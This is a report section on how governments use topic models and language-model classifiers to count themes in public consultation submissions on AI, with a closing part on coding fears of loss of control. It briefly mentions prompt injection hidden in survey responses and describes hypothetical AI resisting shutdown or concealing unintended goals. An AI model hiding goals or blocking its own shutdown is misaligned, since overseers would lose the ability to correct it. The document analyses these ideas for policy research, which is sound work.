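The program typically starts from random values and adjusts both sets of probabilities until they fit the words people wrote. One topic might give high probabilities to "artist", "consent" and "copyright", and another to "water", "power" and "centre". A letter about both subjects might be classed as 70% the first topic and 30% the second. The analyst reads each topic's most probable words and some typical texts, then names the topic.

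Because the model groups submissions by their vocabulary, it can't reliably separate opposite opinions. "AI will destroy jobs in my town" and "AI will not destroy jobs in my town" use almost the same words and will probably land in the same topic. The analyst usually also has to choose the number of topics. With too few, a small group's concern is absorbed into a larger topic, while too many can split one concern across several topics. Very short answers are hard to sort because they contain so few words.

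The Department for Transport tested whether LDA and three clustering methods could recover themes that people had already identified. A language model first split each answer into separate points. LDA then recovered 62% of the themes, and the best clustering method recovered 81%. That method turns each point into numbers that represent its meaning, then groups points whose numbers are close. The department still chose to use language models throughout because they gave more consistent results and were easier to extend.

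### Putting questions to a language model

The department's tool, built with the Alan Turing Institute, uses the fourth method. A language model processes the answers several times, in batches and in random order, and generates a list of themes each time. The tool then merges duplicate themes. Officials read a random sample of answers and add, delete or reword themes. Finally, several models check each answer for every approved theme, and the tool assigns a theme only if most of them select it.

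A language model can identify the illustrator's complaint as being about copyright even though the word never appears, and it can usually tell support from opposition. But it makes mistakes that a word search would not. Reviewers at the department found that the tool sometimes inferred more than the writer had said, or mistook the writer's attitude. Small changes to the instructions altered the results. The model's probabilities did not help to find errors, because they appeared to be close to 100% for every label, including the wrong ones. The department is also testing whether someone could manipulate the analysis by hiding instructions to the model in a survey response.

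Consult, a similar tool made by the British government's Incubator for AI, recorded some people as giving no reason when their reason was missing from its list of themes. For anyone looking for unusual views, this is the most worrying error. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's first live trial, in which Scottish officials used it for a consultation on cosmetic procedures. The tool could mark answers with unlisted reasons as "Other", but it used that label only 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they were removing the tool's "No Reason Given" label.

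Reviewers also used "Other" for general negativity, and occasionally by mistake, so some of the 793 cases were not missed themes. The reviewers later thought most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that the tool produced and then condensed. Keeping more of that list would be an easy improvement.

### The Canadian pipeline and its critics

ISED used the fourth method on the largest scale of any AI consultation in this report. It ran the answers through a survey tool that detects keywords, topics and sentiment. It then built a "classification pipeline" from four language models (Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash) to clean the answers and sort them into themes and subthemes. Staff checked the results at several stages, and outside researchers advised on the method, including how to find meaningful minority opinions. ISED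 disclosed that its report paraphrases some of the pipeline's output and copies some directly.

ISED said these checks ensured "at least a 90% success rate in categorizing responses into specific intents", but it did not define success. The figure could mean that staff agreed with 90% of the labels they checked, or merely that the pipeline assigned some label to 90% of the answers, which would not measure accuracy. When BetaKit asked the minister's office for more detail on how ISED had weighted its classifications, a spokesperson referred it to the published summary and data.

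The political scientist Blair Attard-Frost, in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, lists other gaps. ISED published neither the prompts nor the criteria for assigning a theme, and did not explain why it needed four models. Respondents could not opt out of having language models process their answers. The summary recommends both stronger regulation and faster adoption of AI without indicating how many people wanted each. The missing counts are the most serious gap because they let officials give any theme whatever weight they like.

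The law professor Michael Geist, in *An Illusion of Consensus*, examined a different part of the report, its summary of 32 papers by a government task force of 28 experts. He gave all the papers to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the main themes and areas of disagreement. He compared the results with ISED's summary and concluded that the government had softened the experts' advice. Several experts blamed slow procurement and funding decisions for Canada's difficulties, and the experts disagreed about how quickly to regulate, but the summary makes regulation to support public trust look like a settled aim.

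Geist's method has the same weakness as ISED's, because he also used language models to summarize the papers. He asked specifically about disagreement, which would tend to bring out more of it. His criticism is still easy to test, since anyone can read 32 papers. It does not show that ISED distorted the 64,600 public answers, although ISED used the same approach for the answers as for the papers.

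Geist's colleague Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, points out that people also slant summaries without AI. She worries that a technical process can make a slanted summary look objective. She found calls for strict regulation, penalties and liability laws throughout the report, but mostly "regulatory clarity", streamlined rules, audits and certification in its conclusion. She calls this a convenient consensus around where the government was probably heading anyway. The contrast is real, but the conclusion of the French edition still lists strict liability laws among its security measures.

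Scassa also credits ISED with making such criticism possible. ISED (2026) released the public answers as open data on 2 February 2026, along with the experts' papers and a note on its use of AI. BetaKit's count relied on that data. Outsiders can also use it to estimate the figures that ISED left out. If a researcher hand-coded a random sample of 400 answers and found a theme in 35% of them, the estimate would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, which would be enough to tell a major concern from a minor one.

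### Why classifiers exaggerate rare themes

A classifier, meaning any procedure that decides whether a text contains a theme, can be right 90% of the time and still give a badly wrong count. Suppose 300 of 10,000 submissions, or 3%, express a certain fear, and the classifier is right 90% of the time both when the fear is there and when it is not. It will label 270 of the 300 submissions as expressing the fear, along with 970 of the 9,700 that do not express it. The reported share will be 1,240 submissions, or 12.4%, which is about four times the true share. Nearly four in five of the labelled submissions will not express the fear.

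The error arises because submissions without the theme, any of which could be falsely labeled, far outnumber those with it. It matters much less for common themes. If 35% of submissions contained the fear, the same classifier would label 38% as containing it. If only 3% did, even a classifier that is right 95% of the time would label 7.7%.

An analyst can correct the count by measuring two rates. Sensitivity is the share of submissions containing the theme that the classifier labels with it. Specificity is the share of submissions without the theme that the classifier leaves unlabelled. The reported share combines correct and false labels:

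reported share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example this is (0.124 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.024 / 0.8 = 3%.

Epidemiologists use the same formula for imperfect medical tests, but it requires precise measurements. If the analyst put specificity at 88% instead of 90%, the corrected share would fall to 0.5%, and at 92% it would rise to 5.4%. Measuring specificity to within two points takes about 860 hand-coded submissions that lack the theme. With that much hand-coding, the analyst could estimate the theme's share directly, because a random sample of 900 would estimate a 3% share to within about one point.

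A hand-coded sample is therefore usually the better way to count rare themes, and the classifier is more useful for finding examples of them. In the case above, someone who read the 1,240 labelled submissions would find 270 of the 300 that actually raise the theme and could discard the other 970.

Nobody outside the ministry knows what ISED's 90% measures, so it can't be used in this formula. If the pipeline put each answer into exactly one of 20 categories and spread its 10% of mistakes evenly across the other categories, a category that truly held 3% of answers would appear to hold about 3.2%. If it decided separately whether each theme was present and was wrong 10% of the time, a theme truly present in 3% of answers would appear to be in 12.4%.

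A published margin of error may not reveal the problem either. The Department for Transport gives users a confidence interval for each theme, calculated by repeatedly resampling the labelled answers. These intervals show how much a theme's share might vary with different respondents, but they don't account for labelling errors. For 10,000 submissions, an interval around 12.4% would run from about 11.8% to 13.0% and exclude the true figure.

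### How other governments have tested their tools

Britain has published the most detailed tests. Most of them use the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the tool's labels that reviewers accept, and recall is the share of the reviewers' labels that the tool found. If the tool assigns themes A and B and the reviewer wants A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is two thirds and F1 is 0.8. The testers calculate a score for each answer and average them.

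In the Scottish trial, the average score was 0.76, and reviewers left 60% of answers unchanged. Britain's technology department, DSIT (2025), described the score as "widely considered 'good'", although Makinson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no set definition of a good score. The Incubator then ran a much larger test, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to a consultation about disability benefits. The Incubator's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that the tool scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other.

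The Incubator concluded that its tool was at least as good as a human process, but it based this on a comparison that favours the tool. Reviewers saw the tool's labels before choosing their own, and people tend to accept a suggestion already on the screen. The two scores also come from different rounds, and policy staff gave further feedback on the themes in between. A fairer comparison comes from replies sent through a campaign website, where the Incubator compared the tool and two reviewers on the same answers. The tool's agreement with the two reviewers scored 0.46 and 0.42, while the reviewers' agreement with each other scored 0.48. By this measure the tool was slightly worse than a person, and agreement was not very good even between the reviewers.

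In the Department for Transport's tests, its tool scored 0.75 against answers that people had coded without seeing the tool's labels, and 0.93 when reviewers started from those labels. The two tests used different questions, so seeing the labels may not explain the whole gap, but the lower score is the safer guide to how the tool performs unaided.

| Test | Reviewers saw the tool's labels first | Tool against people (F1) | People against people (F1) |
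|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | Yes | 0.76 | 0.81, on an earlier consultation |
| Disability benefits, main replies | Yes | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Disability benefits, campaign replies, first round | Yes | 0.42 to 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Department for Transport, separate coding | No | 0.75 | Not given as F1 |
| Department for Transport, live use | Yes | 0.93 | Not given as F1 |

How well a tool compares with human coders also depends on how good the coders are. The Department for Transport's tool agreed with crowdworkers slightly better than they agreed with one another. On the question that the department's own researchers coded, they agreed with each other more closely (a kappa of 0.77) than the tool agreed with them (0.60), though this comparison covered only 50 answers.

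These tests provide little evidence about rare themes. The Incubator found that its tool ranked themes in nearly the same order as reviewers did, but the comparison left out any theme found in fewer than 5% of answers. None of the consultations was about AI. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. Officials still need to repeat the tests when they change models, as the Department for Transport had to do while developing its tool.

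Australia used AI to process submissions to a consultation on rules for AI in high-risk settings. According to the OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026), staff removed identifying details, let respondents opt out and checked all of the AI's output against the original submissions. They encountered inaccurate or overly general summaries, software problems and unpredictable costs. The OECD describes the results as validated but gives no accuracy figure, so the Australian results cannot be compared with the British ones.

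Someone also has to be responsible when these tools make mistakes. Guridi, Cheyre and Yang (2024), in *Thoughtful Adoption of NLP for Civic Participation*, interviewed 20 politicians and public servants in Chile and Uruguay about software that analyses citizens' comments. The politicians wanted tools that would show the public that the process was fair and modern, while the public servants wanted to process comments faster and understand them better. Neither group could say clearly who should deal with the harm if a tool worked badly. In Britain, DSIT's public record of its tool, *Consult*, does name a responsible official.

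### What a trustworthy summary must disclose

A reader can judge a summary of submissions only if the government publishes the following:

- what it counted (people, submissions or single answers) and how it treated duplicates and blanks
- the full list of themes with their definitions, and any changes that officials made to the list
- the number of texts under each theme, and the number that fitted none
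- the models, their versions and the exact prompts, or the word lists for a keyword count
- the results of a test on a random sample that people coded without seeing the tool's labels, with sensitivity and specificity for each important theme and the agreement between the human coders
- which passages of the summary a language model wrote, and who checked them
- the submissions themselves, without personal details, so that others can repeat the count

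## Concrete harms people report or expect

Submissions on AI contain many claims of concrete harm, often mixed with predictions and general objections. A concrete harm is a specific injury to identifiable people that has already happened or that they expect soon. A translator who has lost her clients and a student who fears that no work will be left in ten years may both write to the government about jobs, but only the translator is describing a concrete harm. Officials could check her claim against her accounts, while they could check the student's only against forecasts, and the two claims might call for different policies.

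### The parts of a harm claim

A full claim about harm covers what happens, who suffers, who causes it, whether it has already happened, and what remedy the writer wants. A writer's account of these things is a risk framing.

Three replies about the White House's AI Action Plan show how much the parts can vary. One is from Szymczak (2025), an illustrator and designer with clients in the entertainment industry. Another is from the Association of Metropolitan Water Agencies (AMWA), which represents large public water suppliers. The third is from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American civil rights groups. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) quotes the coalition's reply at length.

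| Part of the claim | Szymczak | AMWA | Leadership Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Companies train AI on artists' work and sell the results to the artists' clients | Data centres, and the power generation they require, use large amounts of water | People lose loans, jobs or housing, or police wrongly arrest them |
| Who suffers | The writer and hundreds of thousands of other creators | Water suppliers and, by implication, their customers | Marginalised communities |
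| Whose act | OpenAI, Microsoft and Google | AI companies and related industries | Whoever deploys the AI system |
| Already happened? | Yes for the copying and lost income, no for a new copyright exception | Partly, with more demand to come | Yes |
| Remedy | Consent, licensing, disclosure of training data, labels on AI content | A study of AI's effects on the water supply | Legally enforceable bias audits and impact assessments |

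Szymczak writes that he earned a decent living "until recently". He gives no figures and names no client who left, so an official would have to ask how much income he lost and why. He also writes that the copyright exceptions AI companies were requesting would destroy thousands of small businesses. That is a forecast about a law that did not exist, so it needs a separate check.

Some remedies also do not match the harm. Licensing every picture used to train AI models would compensate Szymczak for the copying, but it might not bring back lost work, because clients could still use the models instead of hiring an illustrator.

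Some submissions contain no claim of harm. Carvão and colleagues set aside 485 replies as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including one that called AI "a huckster scam". Its writer clearly opposes AI, but the quoted words don't identify a harm or who suffers it.

### Imbue's count of individual comments

Imbue, a company that develops AI agents, counted the concerns that individuals raised in NTIA's 2023 consultation on AI accountability. It started with 1,262 comments and kept 1,198 after removing duplicates, non-English comments, image-only comments, and very short or very long ones.

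Imbue's *Methodology for analyzing the individual comments to the NTIA’s AI RFC* lists the 15 yes-or-no questions it put to OpenAI's GPT-4 about each comment. Two concerned the writer's occupation (creative work or software), and two asked whether the writer described a personal harm or harm to a specific group. Nine asked about particular worries:

- economic impacts such as job loss
- copyright or intellectual property
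- bias and discrimination
- loss of privacy
- misinformation
- deepfakes, impersonation and nonconsensual imagery
- cyberterrorism, national security or other countries
- AI that manipulates people or lacks human values
- AI systems that behave out of control

The last two questions asked whether the writer called for regulation and worried that regulating AI properly would be difficult. GPT-4 answered every question at least three times, and Imbue kept the most common answer. The company had first tried asking for summaries, but these often hid important points. It also tried having the model reason before answering, but this led the model to invent concerns the writers had never expressed.

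Imbue checked the answers against two sets of human labels. For the first, its staff answered the questions for 18 comments chosen to cover a range of topics and lengths. For the second, 406 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific labelled 929 comments of up to 2,000 characters each. Each participant read a batch of six comments, including one from the staff's set, and three people read each batch. Imbue discarded the work of participants whose answers differed too much from the staff's or from other participants'.

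GPT-4's answers matched the staff's slightly more often than the recruits' did, though the difference may be due to chance. Both the model and the recruits were more likely to report a concern that was absent than to miss one that was present. The recruits agreed most about the writers' occupations and least about whether the writers feared AI that lacks human values or escapes control.

These checks are weaker than they look. Imbue reworded its questions and adjusted its instructions until the answers for the same 18 comments largely agreed, so a good score partly reflects those adjustments. With only 18 comments, a single mistake also changes the score by more than five percentage points.

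Imbue's *The need for trust* reports that most commenters were pessimistic. Only 9% (roughly 108 people) described a personal harm, while two thirds described harm to a group. Three quarters asked for regulation, and 16% worried that it would be difficult. Among their concerns, job loss, other economic effects and copyright ranked far above discrimination, deepfakes and values alignment (getting AI systems to act on human values). Artists had much the same concerns as other commenters but worried far more about their own income.

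The 9% figure is the most vulnerable to labelling errors. If GPT-4 had been right 95% of the time, both when a personal harm was present and when it was not, the corrected figure would be about 4.4%. Nobody knows the real error rate, but Imbue found that the errors leaned towards "yes", which suggests that the true share was below 9%.

Imbue describes the two-thirds figure as the share of comments about harm that a group "has experienced", but it asked only whether the writer described harm to a specific group. A prediction that translators will lose their jobs could have counted. The figure therefore does not separate writers who reported harm from those who expected it. The 16% also does not mean that everyone else thought regulation would be easy, because most people who asked for rules probably did not discuss how hard those rules would be to write.

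Imbue also had a stake in the debate. Its *Our submission to the NTIA's AI accountability RFC* argued that policy should prevent specific harms and that governments should be able to shut down systems that break the rules. It opposed licences for AI systems and a federal AI agency, at least for now. A finding that the public describes harms and wants regulation suits that position, but Imbue published its code and data, so others can check the count.

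The comments date from June 2023, and none of the 15 questions was about energy, water or children. The ranking shows what worried one self-selected group at the time and doesn't indicate what people would write now.

### Work and copied creative work

More recent descriptions of harm come from Canada's 2025 consultation on its national AI strategy. OpenMedia (2025), a digital rights group, refused to answer the government's questions, which it called biased. Instead, it sent the minister the results of its own survey, with 3,020 responses. The percentages describe people who chose to answer a campaign group's survey, and OpenMedia selected the comments it quoted. The comments still show in some detail what respondents fear and what they want done.

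Most of the quoted comments about work are predictions. A respondent from Ontario argued that people who lose their jobs to AI will need government help while buying less and paying less tax. The respondent wanted large companies to pay more tax when they use AI to replace or outsource workers. Another, from Quebec, feared that workers would lose their skills. OpenMedia itself proposes milder measures, with employers publishing yearly figures on their use of AI and the government funding retraining.

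Amazon and Google also focused on teaching workers new skills in their replies on the AI Action Plan, according to a review of organisations' replies by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Retraining helps someone whose skills are out of date, but does less for someone in an occupation with fewer jobs overall. It also leaves open whether the employer, the worker or the taxpayer bears the cost, which was the Ontario respondent's main point.

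Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented on the AI Action Plan raised the copying of creative work, according to IAPP. Creators usually say that companies used their work without asking and that the resulting products now compete with them. In OpenMedia's survey, 77% said AI developers should not train on copyrighted material without permission, and 84% rejected the idea that innovation justifies unauthorised use, even if protection slows AI development in Canada. A respondent from Quebec also wanted compensation for markets that artists may lose.

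The British government held a consultation on copyright in 2024–25. It preferred an opt-out, which would require creators to find out that their work was being used and then object. Only 3% of respondents supported this option. According to *Dream machine* (2026), support was concentrated among AI developers and large technology companies, and creators from every major discipline replied, including writers, musicians, photographers and journalists.

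Creators who object to AI training on their work want different things. OpenMedia suggests exploring a levy or royalty on AI models trained on Canadian work, similar to arrangements in music and broadcasting. This could satisfy artists who want payment, but it would do little for those who don't want companies to use their work at any price.

Some members of the public see benefits in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, while creators say it harms them. *Hierarchical Narrative Analysis* (2024) compared critics and supporters of the technology in a set of public comments. Critics called training on creative works copyright infringement and wanted regulators to license the technology. Supporters wrote that it gives hope to people who had given up on creative activities, and stressed that the wealth it produces needs to be shared.

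### Privacy, deception and discrimination

Comments on privacy often concern an imbalance of knowledge. A respondent from British Columbia told OpenMedia that AI developers know everything about their users "but share nothing", so governments cannot regulate the developers sensibly. Respondents wanted companies to get informed consent for sensitive information, such as health records, and to delete it once they have processed the request. In the survey, 71% worried about more surveillance by governments or companies.

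In their replies on the AI Action Plan, American organisations frequently asked for a national privacy law that would override state laws, according to IAPP. Such a law could reduce protection for people in states with strict rules.

OpenMedia's respondents worried most about deception. 89% were concerned about misinformation, deepfakes and other fake content, and 76% about scams and other criminal uses. Some of this has already happened. OpenMedia cites fake videos in which Prime Minister Mark Carney appears to promote dubious investments. One respondent from Ontario feared nonconsensual pornography and chatbots that pose as doctors, therapists or lawyers. The same respondent wanted social media sites to remove deepfakes without restricting artistic expression. Nine in ten respondents would make it a crime to create or distribute deepfakes.

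When Canada consulted on AI transparency in 2026, OpenMedia (2026) recommended visible and invisible watermarks and a standard set of icons for AI-generated content. Labels can help viewers recognise material from companies that follow the rules, but fraudsters have good reason to leave them off, and OpenMedia accepts that labels alone are inadequate. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* describes a petition asking the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate companies that make voice-cloning scams possible and to resume work on a rule against impersonating individuals. Consumer Reports adds that Americans lost nearly $3 billion to impostor scams in 2024, a total that does not separate scams using AI from the rest.

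Charities emphasise discrimination more in their submissions than individuals do. In the NTIA consultation, EPIC (2023), a privacy charity, cited White House guidance that organisations should check a system for discrimination before they deploy it and keep checking while they use it. Under the same guidance, people should know how and why an automated system reached a decision about them.

Imbue's low count for discrimination may partly reflect a lack of such explanations. A rejected tenant may never learn that software scored the application, whereas an illustrator can recognise an imitation of her style. A charity that collects many cases can see a pattern that no single applicant could, so the number of individuals who complain about discrimination is a poor guide to how often it occurs.

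Concerns identified in the government's results from Canada's 2025 consultation included bias, misinformation and national security, according to Global News' *AI strategy must prioritize trust as Canadians voice skepticism* (2026). In its 2026 submission, OpenMedia asks that people be able to refuse consent, contest an AI system's decision and appeal to a human. It would reserve notices for important decisions and for moments when people can act on them, because people learn to ignore constant notices.

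### Energy, land and children's learning

Complaints about energy and water are often about a particular place. In 2025 the US Department of Energy asked for views on building AI data centres at 16 sites it manages. The Next 100 Coalition warned of higher electricity bills, pressure on water supplies and risks to public health, and urged the department to slow down and talk to the communities most affected. OpenMedia raised similar concerns about plans for large data centres on Indigenous treaty land in northern Alberta, an area prone to drought. One of its respondents contrasted the water that data centres use for cooling with the lack of safe drinking water in some First Nations communities.

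OpenMedia wants a full environmental assessment before anyone approves a data centre, and a ban on new ones where water or energy is already short. AMWA asked only for a study. A study could inform a national plan, but residents could not use national averages to judge whether their own wells are at risk.

People also disagree about whether data centres are harmful. One comment that Carvão and colleagues discarded reads, "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" IAPP found that many organisations likewise asked the White House for more energy infrastructure to support AI.

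Comments about children mostly concern learning. A respondent from Ontario asked OpenMedia why children would still learn to argue a point at length if every answer is a few seconds away. Another, from Nova Scotia, described students using AI to pass exams without doing the work, which would leave them unable to do research. In *National Science Foundation's Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025), the National Education Association, a union with more than three million members, urged the government to consider AI's growing impact on students and educators.

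The proposed remedies conflict: the Quebec respondent who feared that workers would lose their skills wanted generative AI out of schools, while OpenMedia wants schools to teach children how AI works and how to use it responsibly. Carnegie Mellon University, in its reply on the AI Action Plan, proposed teaching about AI in all subjects. These proposals address different problems, since lessons about AI would not stop pupils from handing in essays written by a chatbot. Adults wrote all of these comments, and they may know more about homework than about what children discuss with a chatbot in private.

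### How the consultation's questions steer the answers

Individuals often write about what worries them, whatever the government asked. NTIA (2023) asked which measures could provide reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, effective, safe and trustworthy, but many people wrote about jobs and copyright. Imbue points out that NTIA is part of the Department of Commerce, which makes income and intellectual property natural subjects. This may have influenced some writers, but individuals also concentrated on copyright two years later, when the National Science Foundation asked on the White House's behalf how to sustain "America's AI dominance" and avoid burdensome requirements.

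Some consultation questions leave little room to report harm. In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2025) asked which federal rules unnecessarily hinder AI. A company can answer by naming a regulation that delays its product, but someone harmed because no regulation exists has no rule to name, and officials could treat their account as off-topic.

Organisations seem to follow the questions more closely, as OpenMedia's two submissions suggest. BetaKit reports that Canada's 2025 consultation asked how to adopt AI safely, build up "Canadian AI champions", attract investment, create infrastructure and earn public trust. OpenMedia rejected those questions, and its submission had separate sections on work, the environment and education. In 2026 it accepted the government's five topics: AI-generated content, people's interactions with AI, information about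 AI systems, incidents, and AI agents. It drew on the same survey of its supporters, but most of its advice was about labels, consent and appeals. An official who read only the second submission might conclude that OpenMedia's supporters cared little about jobs.

A question also influences who replies. Aaronson and Moreno found anonymous individuals defending open-source AI in NTIA's 2024 consultation, and these were probably different people from the artists who responded in 2023. Comparing the two consultations cannot show whether the new question changed people's minds, changed what they chose to mention, or attracted different people. Separating these effects would require an experiment that asked similar groups different questions.

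Many people raising a harm without being asked is stronger evidence of concern than many people mentioning a harm named in the government's question. If the consultation was about something else, people not mentioning a harm is only weak evidence that they aren't concerned about it.

### Individuals, charities and companies in the same consultation

Comparing groups within one consultation avoids part of this problem, because everyone received the same questions. Imbue's *Where are the good policy ideas?* sorts the 2023 NTIA comments by type of writer. It counts 52 corporations, 31 industry groups, 76 non-profits and 27 academic groups, in addition to the individuals.

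Individuals mostly described harms and offered fewer solutions. Many corporations recommended audits or transparency reports without identifying the harm these were meant to prevent. Of the twenty corporations that used the phrase "risk-based", only Imbue opposed the approach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), which represents businesses, opened with AI's benefits and recommended risk-based rules that fill gaps in existing law. Johnson & Johnson wanted a system that encourages companies to find and fix errors rather than penalising them for finding any.

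Non-profits and academics more often asked for enforceable legal standards. But Imbue found that every organisation that mentioned the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary guide to managing AI risks, or a similar standard, did so favourably.

Replies on the AI Action Plan were similarly divided. Carvão and colleagues found that technology companies emphasised American leadership, national security and light regulation, while civil rights groups and other advocates wrote about fairness, accountability and redress for people harmed. Unlike most of the industry, Anthropic asked for mandatory testing of powerful models for national security risks. Carvão and colleagues also describe 463 short, distrustful replies whose writers accused AI companies of theft and feared job losses and environmental damage.

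Their "civil society" category contains 9,318 replies. Most came from individuals, so the category's percentages mainly reflect what individuals said. It also includes charities, trade associations and companies outside the technology sector, such as JPMorgan Chase.

Companies also report or expect harm, often from regulation. The investment firm True Ventures called mandatory assessments of algorithms a "gut punch to startups", and OpenAI warned that a patchwork of state laws could slow innovation. These claims have the same five parts as an illustrator's. The injury is extra cost or delay, the victims are new companies, the cause is legislators, and the remedy is lighter or uniform federal rules. An official should ask True Ventures which startups have already borne such costs, just as one should ask Szymczak how much income he lost. The Leadership Conference asked for the assessments that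 True Ventures opposes, so officials who accept one group's remedy will cause what the other considers a harm.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, extracted the sources cited in 2,664 comments from 40 US government consultations related to AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence overall than those from other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

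That finding covers only longer documents. Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 comments, most of them under two pages and about 80% from individuals. They acknowledge that personal stories are also evidence, but their method counts citations, so an illustrator's account of losing her commissions would score zero even if she attached the cancelled contracts.

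## Stories of AI rebellion and fears of losing control

Some people write to governments about AI harms that have not happened yet. Davis (2025), an individual who replied to the White House about its AI Action Plan, warned of "humans losing control of our own creations". Loss of control means any situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A rebellion narrative is a narrower case in which machines acquire a will of their own and turn against people. Analysts often group both under "safety" or "existential risk", together with fears about what people might do with AI, so officials can learn very little from the label about what the writers want them to prevent.

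### Four fears that look alike

The test sentences in this table are invented, but each resembles something a member of the public might write.

| Framing | Who wants the harmful outcome? | Test sentence | What a rule could address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellion | The machine | "One day the robots will get sick of taking orders and wipe us out." | Little, short of banning such machines |
| Unintended goal | Nobody | "Tell an AI to keep the power grid running at all costs, and it may lock out the engineer who tries to switch it off." | Tests of whether people can shut a system down |
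| Domination by people | A person, company or state | "Whoever owns the best AI will crush every protest before it starts." | Access to powerful systems, limits on surveillance |
| Slow dependence | Nobody | "In twenty years no one at the tax office will be able to check the computer, so we'll have to accept what it says." | Trained staff, working manual procedures |

A coder can separate most cases by asking who wants the harmful outcome. Resistance to being switched off occurs in both of the first two framings, so it can't distinguish them. In a rebellion the machine wants its freedom, whereas the grid controller blocks the engineer only because it can't keep the power running if it is switched off. Phrases such as "the AI wants" are also unreliable evidence, because engineers use them as shorthand. In the tax office, the software may work exactly as its makers intended. Domination by people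 isn't loss of control as defined above, because somebody still commands the system.

Single words are even less reliable. In the AI Action Plan file, a Harvard group warned that AI's power to manipulate voters would pose an "existential challenge to free societies", which is a fear about people using AI. In Canada, ISED reported concern that AI "threatens control over creative works", which is a complaint about copyright. In their instructions to a language model, Carvão and colleagues listed "containment" as a typical phrase both of people worried about catastrophic AI and of people worried about rival countries.

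### Coding a mixed case

Many submissions combine framings, so a coder should answer yes or no for each framing instead of choosing a single label. In *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), a good test case, the campaign group ControlAI wrote that AI companies intend to hand much of their research over to AI systems, that human researchers will rapidly lose relevance, and that "no country or company will be in control of what happens next".

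A coder should mark this passage "yes" for loss of control and for dependence, although with a note that the handover would be fast and deliberate. Domination is a "no" because ControlAI expects nobody to be in charge, and rebellion is a "no" because the passage contains no motive for the machines. The passage leaves open whether the systems would pursue an unintended goal. Coding it only as "existential risk" would omit the most useful detail for a regulator, that companies would choose to make the handover.

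METR's *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) is harder to classify. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, thinks it plausible that AI systems will end up with "unintended and/or malign goals", conceal them and resist attempts to remove them. The word "malign" suggests rebellion, while "unintended" suggests a loss of control. Researchers who code responses need a rule for such cases. A workable one is to code a response as rebellion only if the writer gives the machine a motive of its own, such as resentment or a wish for freedom or power. Under that rule, METR's sentence counts only as an unintended goal.

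The same rule helps classify the risks in simplythought's blog reply to the Australian government. *A Response to Proposals for AI Legislation in Australia* lists "resource conflicts with superhuman AI systems" among the possible catastrophes and calls for rules that cover risks "regardless of intent". A system can compete with people for electricity or land without being hostile to them, so "conflict" need not mean a war. The reply also lists cyberattacks, which belong under domination by people only if a person directs them.

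Some texts don't say how AI would cause harm. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction could follow from any of the four framings, so the codebook also needs a label for "mechanism not stated". Without it, coders will assume the framing they know best.

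### How often these fears appear in submissions

No one appears to have published a count of rebellion narratives in submissions on AI. The analyses of the American, Canadian and Australian consultations don't separate the four framings either, and give only rough rankings of broader categories.

According to Imbue, individuals who sent comments to NTIA in 2023 mentioned uncontrollable systems far less often than jobs and copyright. Imbue's question about systems that "behave out of control" would cover both a robot revolt and the overzealous grid controller, and perhaps a self-driving car with a software fault.

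Carvão and colleagues sorted replies to the AI Action Plan consultation into six worldviews, including "Safety Advocate", which combined existential harm, alignment, containment and safe deployment. They call this group "smaller", but their leading examples are Anthropic, which wanted tests for national security risks, and Intel, which wanted secure hardware, and neither example is about AI rebellion. Their model could assign each reply at most two worldviews, so a letter about copyright and jobs that ended with a line about machines taking over might not have received the safety label. The model would probably have discarded a one-line joke about killer robots.

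Other analyses of the same file don't show how common rebellion stories are either. IFP tagged about one in eight of the organisations' recommendations as collecting evidence of AI's risks, but those recommendations cover model testing and incident reports for risks of every kind. Nearly all individuals wrote about copyright, but the same letters could also contain rebellion stories. IAPP's *AI in every home* doesn't list loss of control among the main themes of the comments.

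ISED's summary of the Canadian replies doesn't list loss of control either. Its closest entry is "cognitive dependency", a concern about education that resembles the fear of slowly becoming dependent on AI. BetaKit took its four themes from that summary, so its count could not include concerns that ISED had left out. At least one participant did raise the subject. In *Canada's AI Strategy Should be Focused on Responsible Innovation*, arcanistzed asked the government to treat large-scale, long-term harm from AI as "a central planning scenario". Nobody has established how many other replies raised it.

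The Australian Government reported calls for guardrails against "unforeseen risks" from the most powerful models, but did not say how many there were. z0u (2023) made one such call in *Submission to government*, a reply prepared with a local AI safety group, and thought the official discussion paper underestimated existential risk. If many such replies come from organised communities, their number will reflect how active those communities are more than how common the fear is.

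A questionnaire can also leave out loss of control. *AI Regulation in the European Union* reproduces part of a European consultation questionnaire that asked people to rate six concerns from 1 to 5, including discrimination, inaccuracy, and actions nobody can explain. Someone afraid of losing control of AI would have had to express that fear through the general item "AI may endanger safety".

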